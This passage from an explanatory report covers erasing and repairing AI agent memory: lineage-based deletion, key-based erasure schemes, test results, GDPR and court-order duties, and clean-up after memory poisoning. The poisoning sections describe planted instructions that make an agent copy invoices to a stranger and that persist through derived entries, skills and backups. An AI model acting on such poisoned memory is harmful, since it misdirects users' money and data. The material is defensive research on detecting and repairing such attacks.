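A record of a memory's lineage is useful for deletion only if it includes every item that could have passed on the secret. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for choosing a memory's parents. The attributed rule picks the items that seem most related to the new memory, which in their tests were the three with the most similar embeddings. The strict rule, which they call "sound", includes everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory, even items it doesn't appear to have used.

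Ohrimenko shows why a narrower rule can fail, using a conversation in which the model sees only the last five messages. The user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model's reply in message 4 draws on this. By message 8, message 1 is no longer in the context, but message 4 is, and the reply reveals the location again. As with Alice's profile entry, the deletion has to cover everything derived from the original, directly or indirectly.

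The strict rule supports a simple proof that a memory that doesn't descend from the forgotten message can't carry information from it, provided the inputs are independent of each other. Nothing in such a memory's context descended from the message either, because otherwise the memory would be a descendant too. The same holds for each text in that context, and so on back to the original inputs. The memory therefore depends only on other inputs, the model's weights and chance. The proof doesn't cover a fact that the user mentions twice, because the inputs that mention it aren't independent.

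The attributed rule has no such guarantee, because a model can take one detail from a text that otherwise has little to do with what it is writing. To provide that guarantee, the strict rule also deletes many memories that contain no part of the secret.

### Four methods compared

The strict rule determines which memories must be erased, but a deployer still needs a way to erase them. One option is to find and delete them, as DeLLM does. The other options use cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key.

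| Method | Memories derived from the deleted item | Old files and backups |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLM | Removed | Not covered |
| One key per object | Still readable | Deleted item unreadable |
| One key per period | Still readable | Deleted item unreadable |
| Linera, strict rule | Unreadable | Deleted item and derived memories unreadable |

The last column assumes that the software encrypted the data before anyone copied them and that no copy of the key survives.

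**DeLLM**, Ohrimenko's system, keeps a graph of which messages the model saw when it wrote each reply:

1. When the user sends a message, the software searches the stored messages and selects up to five that are similar enough to be relevant.
2. It sends these and the new message to a model that keeps no memory of its own.
3. It stores the message and the reply, and adds an arrow in the graph from every message in the prompt to the reply.
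4. When the user asks to delete something, it finds the matching messages, follows the arrows to everything that depends on them, and removes the whole set.

Unlike ordinary chat software, DeLLM doesn't automatically include the latest messages in the first step. If it did, each reply would depend on the one before, and deleting one message would delete the rest of the conversation. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, choosing only a few messages instead of using the full history lowered accuracy on human conversations from 84% to 79%, but raised it on a long list of facts from 68% to 89%.

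In tests on short facts about invented people, deletion cut accuracy on the facts the user had asked to remove from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% of a model with no memory. Accuracy on the other facts didn't fall. But these tests only measured the agent's answers. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion allows the software to mark messages as removed and leave them on disk, so DeLLM alone doesn't erase copies in free pages or backups. DeLLM also doesn't link one user message to another, so "I usually run next to river Seine" can survive a request to forget Paris.

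With **one key per object**, the software encrypts each memory and its embedding with a separate key, and destroys that key to forget the memory. This makes all stored copies unreadable, including those in backups the operator can't edit. However, the summary has its own key, so it remains readable.

Using **one key per period** reduces the number of keys. In the version that Ameur and colleagues tested, one key covers five sessions. To erase a message, the software re-encrypts everything else from those sessions with a new key and destroys the old one. It also re-encrypts any summary of the message, so the summary stays readable.

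Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a variant for vector databases that made 500 deleted embeddings unreadable in 2.5 milliseconds and produced a signed record of the event. Auditors can use the signature to confirm that the operator's software recorded a key change, but not that nobody kept the old key. Embeddings that someone copied before the change also remain readable. The researchers warn that a key stored in SQLite can survive in free pages after deletion, so they recommend keeping keys in separate hardware or overwriting them in memory before deleting them.

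**Linera**, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, makes the key of each memory depend on the keys of its parents:

k_s = F(S, t_s)  for a source s

k_d = H(k_p1, …, k_pm, F(S, t_d))  for a memory d with parents p1 to pm

Here S is the system's secret state, and t is a random public label that identifies an item. F computes a secret value from the state and a label, and H combines several keys into one. Nobody can compute H's output without all its inputs, so a reader needs the key of every parent to open a memory, and needs the keys of the parents' parents to compute those keys.

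F is a puncturable function, which means the software can give up the ability to compute one of its values and still compute all the others. It works like a tree of secret numbers in which each number generates the two below it and each label leads to one leaf. To erase an item, the software deletes the numbers on the path to that item's leaf and keeps only the numbers that branch directly off the path. These can generate every other leaf but not the deleted one.

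After Alice asks Linera to forget the message with her door code, Linera can no longer compute that message's key. As a result, it also can't compute the keys of the summary and the extracted fact, or of the profile entry written from the summary. The encrypted copies then can't be decrypted wherever they are stored, including in backups that the software can't reach. Linera also encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on all its members. Before forgetting an item, Linera decrypts the affected groups, and afterwards it rebuilds them without the lost memories.

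### The test with 71 secrets

Ameur and colleagues tested these key schemes on LoCoMo, a collection of very long two-person conversations. In the larger of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the memory for ten conversations with a total of 5,953 turns. The researchers had planted 71 secrets, such as a door code and an invented name for the building's manager, and then had the system forget the turns that contained them.

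The attacker received every file and the current keys. A secret counted as recovered if the attacker found its exact text in a readable record or in a file's raw bytes, used an embedding to identify it among 100 candidates, or found a readable derived memory that still mentioned its topic. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered. It includes an earlier run with a smaller model, and a run in which the larger model wrote memories from four turns at a time instead of summarising whole sessions.

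| Method | Smaller model, sessions (35 secrets) | Larger model, sessions (71 secrets) | Larger model, four turns (71 secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| One key per object or per period | 22 | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, strict rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these recoveries are partial. With the larger model and session summaries, 60 of the 67 secrets that survived deletion by key were readable word for word in a derived memory. For the other seven, the attacker had only the topic or a match from an embedding. All 13 leaks under the attributed rule revealed only the topic. Knowing that someone has a new door code is far less useful than knowing the code, but when the secret is a medical diagnosis, the topic alone may reveal it.

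The larger model copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly, and the smaller one copied 14 of 35, so a more capable model can make derived memories a bigger problem. The researchers didn't test any model above seven billion parameters. Leading models may copy more or less often, which would change the figures for the other methods but not the strict rule's guarantee.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods with separate keys, because in the test they erased only the turn the user named. A deployer with a complete lineage record could also destroy the key of every derived memory and get the same result. Most of the improvement therefore comes from recording each memory's parents. With Linera, the software also can't overlook a recorded descendant, even if an error or crash interrupts the clean-up.

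Linera's guarantee also has conditions. The attacker must not have had the keys before the deletion. An old backup of the secret state would undo the deletion, so the state has to stay out of ordinary backups, for example in a hardware security module. The software must have access to the whole prompt each time the model writes a memory, and if a tool reads memory by another route, that read would not be recorded. Linera also leaves the lineage graph unencrypted, so an attacker can still see that a deleted item existed, when the agent stored it and how many memories came from it.

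### The cost of the strict rule

The strict rule erases a memory if the user forgets any of the turns behind it. Suppose the user forgets a random share p of all turns, and a memory was built from f turns, counting those it inherited through earlier summaries. Each turn survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f turns do:

P(memory survives) ≈ (1 − p)^f

With p = 1% and f = 4, about 4% of memories are lost (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). With f = 100, about 63% are lost (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The share lost therefore depends heavily on how much text the model reads when it writes a memory. A session summary can easily depend on more than 100 turns, because the model often reads earlier summaries while writing it, and each of those has its own sources.

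The two runs of the larger model confirm this. The answer scores in the table measure how closely the agent's answers match a reference, from 0 to 100. They cover only questions whose evidence the user hadn't deleted, so in an ideal system deletion wouldn't lower them.

| Measure | Session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when 1% of turns are forgotten | 73.0% | 3.8% |
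| Memories lost when 10% are forgotten | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score, nothing forgotten | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten, after rewriting | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 10% forgotten | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Answer score, 10% forgotten, after rewriting | 27.3 | 31.9 |

At p = 1%, the formula predicted losses of 77.2% for session summaries and 3.8% for short windows, close to the measured losses. The 77.2% figure is an average over memories with very different values of f, so putting the average f of 181.5 into the formula gives a somewhat higher result.

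Short windows reduce the loss because the model receives only a few turns and no earlier memories. In these tests they also gave better answers before any deletion, perhaps because a small model drops fewer details from a short excerpt. The smaller model gave its best answers with windows of two or four turns, and worse ones as the windows grew. But it also copied secrets word for word more often from short windows, so a deployer who shortens them without tracking lineage may leave more secrets behind. Short windows also don't suit every kind of memory. A profile that sums up months of work needs many sources, so its f will be large however the agent collects them.

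Rewriting restores what the strict rule removed by accident. After a deletion, the model rewrites the lost memories from the surviving messages and memories, so the new versions can't contain anything from the forgotten turn. At p = 1%, the model had to redo 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn windows, it had to redo only 57 short excerpts. Rewriting requires the original messages, so a deployer who deletes transcripts early to protect privacy can't restore memories this way.

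Keeping the surviving messages searchable also reduces the loss in the meantime. With the smaller model and 1% of turns forgotten, the share of questions for which searches of derived memories alone found evidence from the right session fell from 63.2% to 18.9%. When the agent could also search the original messages, the share fell from 79.5% to 70.2%.

Existing products may be poorly suited to this kind of deletion. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to Mem0, forgetting two messages left only one of 11 memories, because Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. In a longer test, three of 130 memories survived. No secret remained in either case, but losing almost every memory would be a poor result for a user who wanted to forget one remark. To avoid this, Mem0 would need to show the model fewer messages or rewrite its memories after each deletion request.

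Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In a store of a million items where each memory came only from original messages, a deletion took about nine milliseconds. Searching the encrypted embeddings took about a third of a second, but the researchers expect a better index to shorten that.

### What no storage scheme removes

A fact can survive in messages that weren't derived from the deleted one, as when Alice mentions her door code twice. To erase the fact, the user or the software has to find each separate mention.

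Finding the messages to erase is much harder when none of them states the fact. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in conversations covering one to three months of work, family and social life. Other messages pointed to each secret only in combination. For example, a contract names a company, a filing names its owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse.

The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. They then gave a model the surviving evidence and a multiple-choice question it could decline to answer. The four models tested still inferred 85% to 99% of the secrets across five memory designs. The lineage rules can't prevent this, because the remaining messages were never derived from the deleted one.

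The assistant's answers made it seem that the store held less than it did. In the design that saves and retrieves individual messages, the assistant's own search led to the right answer for only 57% to 60% of the secrets, although the store held evidence for almost all of them. A different question or a better search could have found that evidence.

Breaking every combination would have taken an average of three further deletions and never more than five. Yet when a model chose ten further deletions from 20 messages suggested by a search, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be worked out, mainly because the search didn't return the right messages. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from a larger set helped more than deleting all 20 of the original suggestions.

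The researchers designed every secret to leave such a trail, so these rates don't show how often real secrets can be inferred. A random door code leaves no trail unless someone repeats it, whereas an illness or a planned merger affects appointments, payments and travel. For facts that leave a trail, a deployer can promise to delete a statement and anything the agent derived from it, but can't promise that the fact will be impossible to infer.

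Destroying a key also does not erase readable copies that left the system before the request, such as those in connected services or anything an attacker has already decrypted.

A delete command also doesn't remove information from model weights if a provider has already trained a model on the conversation. Removing facts from weights is a separate field called machine unlearning, and its less compute-intensive methods can leave the information extractable.

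## How is a poisoned memory cleaned up?

A deployer who discovers that an agent is copying invoices to a stranger may not know which memory entries are responsible or how many there are, unlike a user who asks an agent to forget a specific fact such as a door code. The deployer also needs evidence of how the content got in and which sessions it affected, and has to deal with the invoices already sent. Ameur and colleagues treat repairing a memory after a source proves wrong as a matter of integrity, and erasing a source as a matter of confidentiality.

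Erasure and repair therefore have different standards of success. Old text in a free database page is a problem for confidentiality, but it can't mislead an agent that never loads it. A repair also has to leave the agent with enough good memories to do its work.

### From the first alarm to a list of bad entries

*Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* (Chalef, 2026) sets out the clean-up sequence of Zep, a company that sells a memory service built on a knowledge graph: quarantine the source, trace what the system derived from it, remove the malicious meaning, and verify that good memories survived. Researchers have tested similar steps separately, on faults they planted themselves, but Chalef reports no test of the whole sequence.

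In Zep, a deployer can quarantine a source before deleting anything by changing its label so that filtered searches skip it. In products that load memory automatically, such as Claude Code, the nearest equivalent is to switch memory off. The deployer should also end running sessions, since their prompts may still contain the old memory. Pausing all writes in the meantime would stop the agent from copying poisoned content into new entries, though the clean-up studies don't measure how much this helps.

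Tracing is easiest when the deployer already suspects a source. Zep links each fact to the messages, documents or records that contributed to it. It also records when it added the fact, and the content of a message can't change that timestamp. If a deployer knows when a compromised account began writing, they can filter by date to list every fact that Zep has added since then and every older fact that it has marked invalid since then.

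Without a suspect, the deployer has to work backwards from the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, replay a harmful event several times, each time without one of the memories that the agent had retrieved:

influence(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

The software scores how harmful the agent's answer is with and without each memory. A large difference suggests that the memory caused the harm. The software combines this difference with a second score that flags memories contradicting similar ones, then removes the highest-ranked memories. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 70% to zero on question answering and from 83.3% to zero on a reasoning task. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74% and 87.3%.

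The method is weaker when several poisoned memories support the same behaviour, because removing one may not change it. The method also did much worse in another group's test. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to 150 cases that included outdated and misfiled memories as well as poisoned ones. The method removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories, even though it received scoring information that the other methods did not.

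Removing entries based on their source may work better than judging their content. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 hostile entries in a memory store and compared seven recovery procedures. The score, from 0 to 1, combined how much poison a procedure removed, how much useful memory it kept and how well it prevented the poison from returning. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036. The benchmark is small, and its author also wrote the tool that did best, but the result is consistent with how poorly content filters perform on plausible false facts.

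When an instruction was embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic procedure in that test could remove the instruction without also destroying the true fact beside it. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing good ones.

### MemoRepair: withdraw first, then rebuild

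Once the deployer has identified a bad source, the memories derived from it still need attention. MemoRepair, a system by Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, handles them as follows:

1. It follows recorded links from the bad source to everything the agent derived from it.
2. It withdraws all these items immediately, so the agent can't use any of them during the repair.
3. It checks which items it can rebuild from material that is still valid, for example by rewriting a summary from the remaining messages.
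4. It chooses which of these are worth rebuilding.
5. It tests each new version and returns it to service only if it passes and any rebuilt items it depends on have passed too.

The choice in step 4 is an optimisation problem:

maximise Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ is the weight given to cost. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding a profile while a summary the profile needs is still withdrawn. A standard graph algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

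Zhao and colleagues deleted a source, corrected it or changed a tool that the agent used, then compared MemoRepair with six memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep. The six systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from step 2 if the recorded links are complete.

On a benchmark of tool use, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the candidate items after deletions and 45.1% after corrections. On a benchmark of long-running tasks, it restored 5.1% and 33.1%, respectively. It achieved at least 91% of the result of attempting every possible repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost. Most of the affected items stayed withdrawn, so a deployer should expect the agent to have less usable memory after a repair.

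Missing links quickly weaken the protection. When 1% of them were removed at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. The study didn't test poisoning attacks. A deployer could delete a known hostile source the same way, but the rebuilt items might still draw on other poisoned entries that nobody had found.

Some surviving items are still correct, however. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected false facts in an agent's memory and found that only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from them needed repair. For example, a conclusion that requires either A or B remains true if A is false but B holds. The researchers had a model link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links reached about half of the derived memories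 but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of randomly chosen links reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

When the researchers corrected the source but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly. Removing the conclusion too raised this to 99.6%. Partial links may therefore be enough to repair an honest mistake. They are riskier after an attack, because a summary with the right conclusions can still contain the attacker's instruction. They are also unsuitable for privacy deletion, because any derived memory might contain the secret.

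### Wiping, restoring or removing selected entries

| Method | What the deployer loses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole store | All good memories, and the evidence in the store | Copies elsewhere, and the original source |
| Restore a snapshot | Everything the agent learned since the snapshot | Poison older than the snapshot, copies elsewhere, and the original source |
| Remove selected entries | Good entries removed by mistake | Unidentified poison, derived entries without recorded links, and the original source |

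Wang and colleagues compared wiping with several kinds of selective repair. Their 150 cases covered shopping, travel and customer support, and the agent ran on GPT-4o. They identified the faulty memories for each method. A repair succeeded if the agent then correctly answered the request that had gone wrong. They then repeated the request in a fresh session with the repaired memory. The "stayed fixed" column combines the two results.

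| Method | Answer fixed | Fixed answers that failed again | Stayed fixed, share of all cases | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Delete all memories retrieved for the request | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19.3% | 78.9% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Selective rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 100% |
| Selective rollback, redoing every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 100% |

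Selective rollback, the researchers' own method, traces a faulty memory's effects through the agent's claims, plans and tool calls. It keeps whatever has independent support and redoes only the affected steps that the answer depends on. It fixed the most answers, but more of them stayed fixed when the agent redid every step. Redoing every step took 24 model calls per case, compared with 5.7 for selective rollback. In 50 other cases, most with several poisoned memories, selective rollback fixed 68% and wiping fixed 6%. Wiping probably did badly because the agent needed its good memories to answer.

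The test provides less evidence about removing poison from derived memories. A derived memory could stay if a single trusted source supported even part of it. In the main test, 141 of 143 derived memories passed this check, and the software quarantined none. The results therefore come mainly from deleting entries already known to be bad and redoing the work that used them.

A deployer might instead ask the agent to clean its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a general request that didn't name the hostile entry. Across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the poison was gone in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it was gone with all the required good memories intact in only 56.1%. The best and worst combinations both used A-MEM (93.3% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and 21.2% on Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so a good result with one agent is weak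 evidence of how the same memory system will perform with another.

Neither study tested restoring a snapshot. The snapshot has to predate the poisoning, and it may be old because a planted instruction can lie dormant for many sessions. Restoring it can also bring back entries that users have since deleted, unless a scheme such as Linera has made them unreadable. The deployer can instead use Zep's date filters to list what the agent knew before the incident and check the repaired memory against that list.

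### What the agent has already done

Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback: reverting stored state, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world. They count 27 works with at least one kind and consider the last the rarest. None of the works they classified reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes. Wang and colleagues report both, but their method repairs only the agent's own records. It can't recall an invoice that has already been sent, so the deployer has to contact the recipient or otherwise limit the harm.

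Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm. The restored agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the outside service may treat it as new. The agent could then pay a bill twice or reuse a permission it had already used up. Ding and colleagues describe a remedy in which the software records irreversible effects and reuses the recorded result instead of sending the request again. MemTX, a design summarised in *When Evidence Changes* (2026), blocks irreversible tool calls while the agent's new beliefs are still provisional.

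### Evidence for a repair, or erasure for a user?

When a new claim contradicts a stored fact, Zep marks the old fact invalid but keeps it. If a stranger's message replaces a supplier's bank details, the agent will retrieve the false details until someone repairs the memory. The true details remain in Zep's graph, linked to the message that displaced them, so an investigator can see what happened and easily recover the correct details.

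Deleting the stranger's message doesn't make the old bank details valid again, so an operator has to do that separately. Zep removes a derived fact only if no other source supports it. This protects good facts, but a lie repeated in two messages can survive the deletion of one. Names and summaries that draw on several sources may also keep the hostile wording. Chalef describes these limits but gives no measurements. Zhao and colleagues found that Zep's ordinary updates left 69.8% to 89.1% of affected items available, but they didn't test tracing and deleting them by hand.

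Keeping this history is a problem when a user wants something erased. If Alice asks Zep's customer to erase her old address, marking it invalid leaves it stored and readable. Other repair tools have the same conflict. Wang and colleagues allow quarantined memories to stay in a separate audit area, and Munirathinam's tool makes its purges reversible by default. Ding and colleagues note that if a ledger never permits changes to past entries, honouring an erasure request would break that rule.

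*MutMem* (2026) describes a compromise for wiping a whole memory store. After a person confirms the purge, the software deletes the database and signs a receipt that lists counts and categories but no hashes of the deleted content. Someone could use the hash of a short secret, such as a door code, to check guesses. The receipt wouldn't help anyone reconstruct an attack, so the deployer has to finish investigating before the purge or keep the necessary evidence elsewhere.

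### Why the contamination can return

A poisoned memory can return after deletion because the agent has already copied it. In MemoryDojo, hostile content often came back through entries written after the original one. Saved skills need a separate search, since many agents store them outside the main memory. Some skills are small sets of trained model weights, and cleaning the memory store doesn't change them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, such a skill suppressed 12.5% of the material it was supposed to forget when they repaired only the store, and 86.4% when they also repaired the weights.

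Copies on other machines can undo a local repair. If a colleague's copy of a repository still contains a planted instruction file, the next synchronisation may bring it back. Restoring an old backup may do the same. The original source, such as the stranger's email, can also poison the memory again if the agent can still read it.

A failed deletion or update can also leave the fault in place. In Wang and colleagues' tests with outdated memories, 78.1% of the repaired answers failed again when the researchers repeated the request, so a correct answer straight after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. As when testing a deletion, the deployer should use a fresh session and a copy of the memory, and try related tasks as well as the original request.

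## When must memory be deleted, and when must it be kept?

The law sometimes requires a deployer to erase a memory or to keep it as evidence. In the EU, the person a memory is about can often demand its erasure. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to keep data that its users have already deleted.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives the right to erasure to the person the data are about, who may not be the agent's user. If an agent reads Alice's email and stores a note about a colleague's illness, the right to have that note erased belongs to the colleague.

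The right isn't absolute. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators work together, lists six grounds for demanding erasure:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
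- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The organisation collected the data from a child, on the basis of consent, when offering an online service.

Even then, the organisation can refuse if it needs the data for one of five reasons:

- Freedom of expression and information.
- A legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task.
- Public health.
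- Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work.
- Legal claims.

An organisation must erase the data without undue delay and answer the request within a month, which it can extend by up to two more. According to *GDPR Article 17 right to erasure*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the month starts when the request arrives, and the organisation must also tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines can be far smaller, such as the €6,000 the Dutch regulator imposed on a recruitment company for ignoring requests.

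An exception to the duty to erase needs a specific reason. Malta's regulator ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because no law required the insurer to keep the data. An AI sales agent that remembers every enquiry in case it proves useful could face the same objection.

A lawful refusal to erase data doesn't entitle a deployer to let its agent keep using them. The EDPB says organisations should still protect the data, for example by restricting their use or storing them separately. A deployer who needs a memory for a legal claim could therefore move it to a store the agent can't search.

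### How duties divide between deployer and provider

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a company that uses an agent in its work is the controller. A provider that runs the agent for the company is normally a processor, like a travel agency that books trips for the company's staff.

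The deployer therefore has to answer the erasure request even if the provider holds the only copy. The AEPD expects the deployer to document where data goes and the role of each outside service, including the provider's subcontractors. If a provider wants to use the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model, the deployer has to check whether that is lawful.

These roles are harder to assign when an agent calls many services. In a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists this difficulty as a new risk of agentic AI, but says organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is explicitly not guidance.

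### What regulators say about backups and agent memory

In 2025, thirty-two authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations responded. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many deployers may have a procedure that nobody has tried. Some organisations treated closing an account as erasure while keeping the data in their internal systems. The survey covered organisations of all kinds, from hospitals to online casinos, and didn't focus on AI.

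Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup may be unwise, because an organisation may need it intact after a ransomware attack. In that case, the organisation should record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. For an agent, this means repeating the deletions before the agent loads the restored memory. The EDPB has not settled how long data may stay in a backup before the delay becomes undue, but says it may issue guidance.

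The AEPD is more specific about agents. It says deployers must design memory from the start so that people can exercise their rights, including erasure, over both logs and the memory the agent works from. It recommends separating memory by purpose, case and user, setting strict retention periods, and recording where data came from and how it changed. It also distinguishes switching off memory storage from telling the agent in a prompt to disregard what it has stored. This guidance is not a ruling against any product, but regulators and customers can cite it as a standard.

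### Are embeddings and summaries personal data?

No European regulator appears to have ruled on whether a deployer must erase the embeddings and summaries that an agent derived from someone's data. The AEPD comes closest, describing vector databases and summaries as ways to implement agent memory and saying that the right to erasure applies to memory that contains personal data. It does not say when an embedding counts as personal data.

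A summary that names Alice is easy to classify as personal data because it is readable information about an identifiable person. Removing her name may not be enough, since "the customer at 14 Mill Lane with the new door code" would still identify her. The regulators found that some organisations only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which the EDPB says doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

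Embeddings are harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a relative test, and the EDPB adopted it in draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. A deployer who holds an embedding together with Alice's user identifier can easily link the two. A storage company that holds only the embedding might argue that it is anonymous to the company, but that argument is weaker now that researchers have used a freely available tool to recover names from deleted embeddings.

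The rules may still change. The consultation on the EDPB's draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed a new definition of personal data based on the same judgment, and the EDPB and the regulator for EU institutions expressed "marked unease" about it, according to the National Law Review. Until the rules are settled, it is safer for a deployer to treat an embedding of personal data as personal data.

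Whether logical deletion, which leaves the data on disk, counts as erasure is also open to argument. Chakraborttii and colleagues say it may breach Article 17, and cite EDPB guidelines for the rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible. But those guidelines are about search engines, and the EDPB considers them only partly relevant to other organisations. A better argument comes from *Nowak* (2017), in which the Court of Justice described erasing copies of exam scripts as destroying them, since text that a file reader can still recover has not been destroyed.

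### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had illegally trained models on the newspaper's articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) says Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

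Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order included temporary chats and the outputs that OpenAI's business customers received through its programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

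OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments and with the GDPR. Dataconomy reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms allow it to keep data for legal reasons. The order did conflict with the GDPR. The exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so it doesn't apply to a US court order, although OpenAI could have argued that the exception for legal claims applied.

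The two sides ended the dispute by agreement, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from accounts linked to listed website domains, wherever the users were. OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

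The order concerned output logs, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI kept deleted memory entries. But an assistant's answer can repeat a memory, and the log of that answer would then preserve it.

The case shows that companies can't promise deletion unconditionally. OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them, and for more than four months that exception applied to most of its consumer users. Deployers outside the lawsuit were also affected. If they had built an agent on OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement, they could delete a customer's memory from their own database while OpenAI kept outputs containing the same facts. Deployers therefore need to include the same exception in their promises to users or use a provider that stores nothing.

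Even if the provider retains nothing, a court can order the deployer to preserve its own memory store. For the data the order covers, the deployer must then suspend automatic expiry, compaction that discards originals, and the destruction of encryption keys.

### What technical guidance counts as erasure

The main US guideline on erasing storage devices is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which replaced a 2014 version. NIST's 2025 draft of the guideline defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so whether data count as erased depends on how hard someone might try to recover them.

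Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises the three methods:

- **Clear** overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual recovery.
- **Purge** protects against laboratory techniques, for example through cryptographic erasure.
- **Destroy** makes the device unusable, for example by shredding it.

NIST's "purge" applies to a storage device, so it covers less than purging an agent's memory. A deployer could sanitise an old disk perfectly while the agent kept loading Alice's door code from a new one.

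According to NIST (2025), the 2025 version's guidance on cryptographic erasure allows more types of key, refers to an international standard for wiping keys, and clarifies when it may be acceptable to rely on keys that someone else manages. The last point matters for hosted memory. If a cloud provider encrypts many customers' memories with one key, destroying that key to erase one person's data would erase everyone else's too. Even with separate keys, the deployer depends on the provider to destroy every copy of the key.

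RAND's control on purging stored prompts and results is instead meant to keep an AI system from retrieving memory that is no longer needed. The goal is to prevent the reuse of dangerous queries, the exposure of private data and the use of old tool results. Logical deletion could achieve much of that if every derived memory is hidden too, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the data on the disk. The control also doesn't include a test of whether data are gone, so it is more useful for deciding what to remove than for showing that the removal worked.

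### What proof a vendor can give

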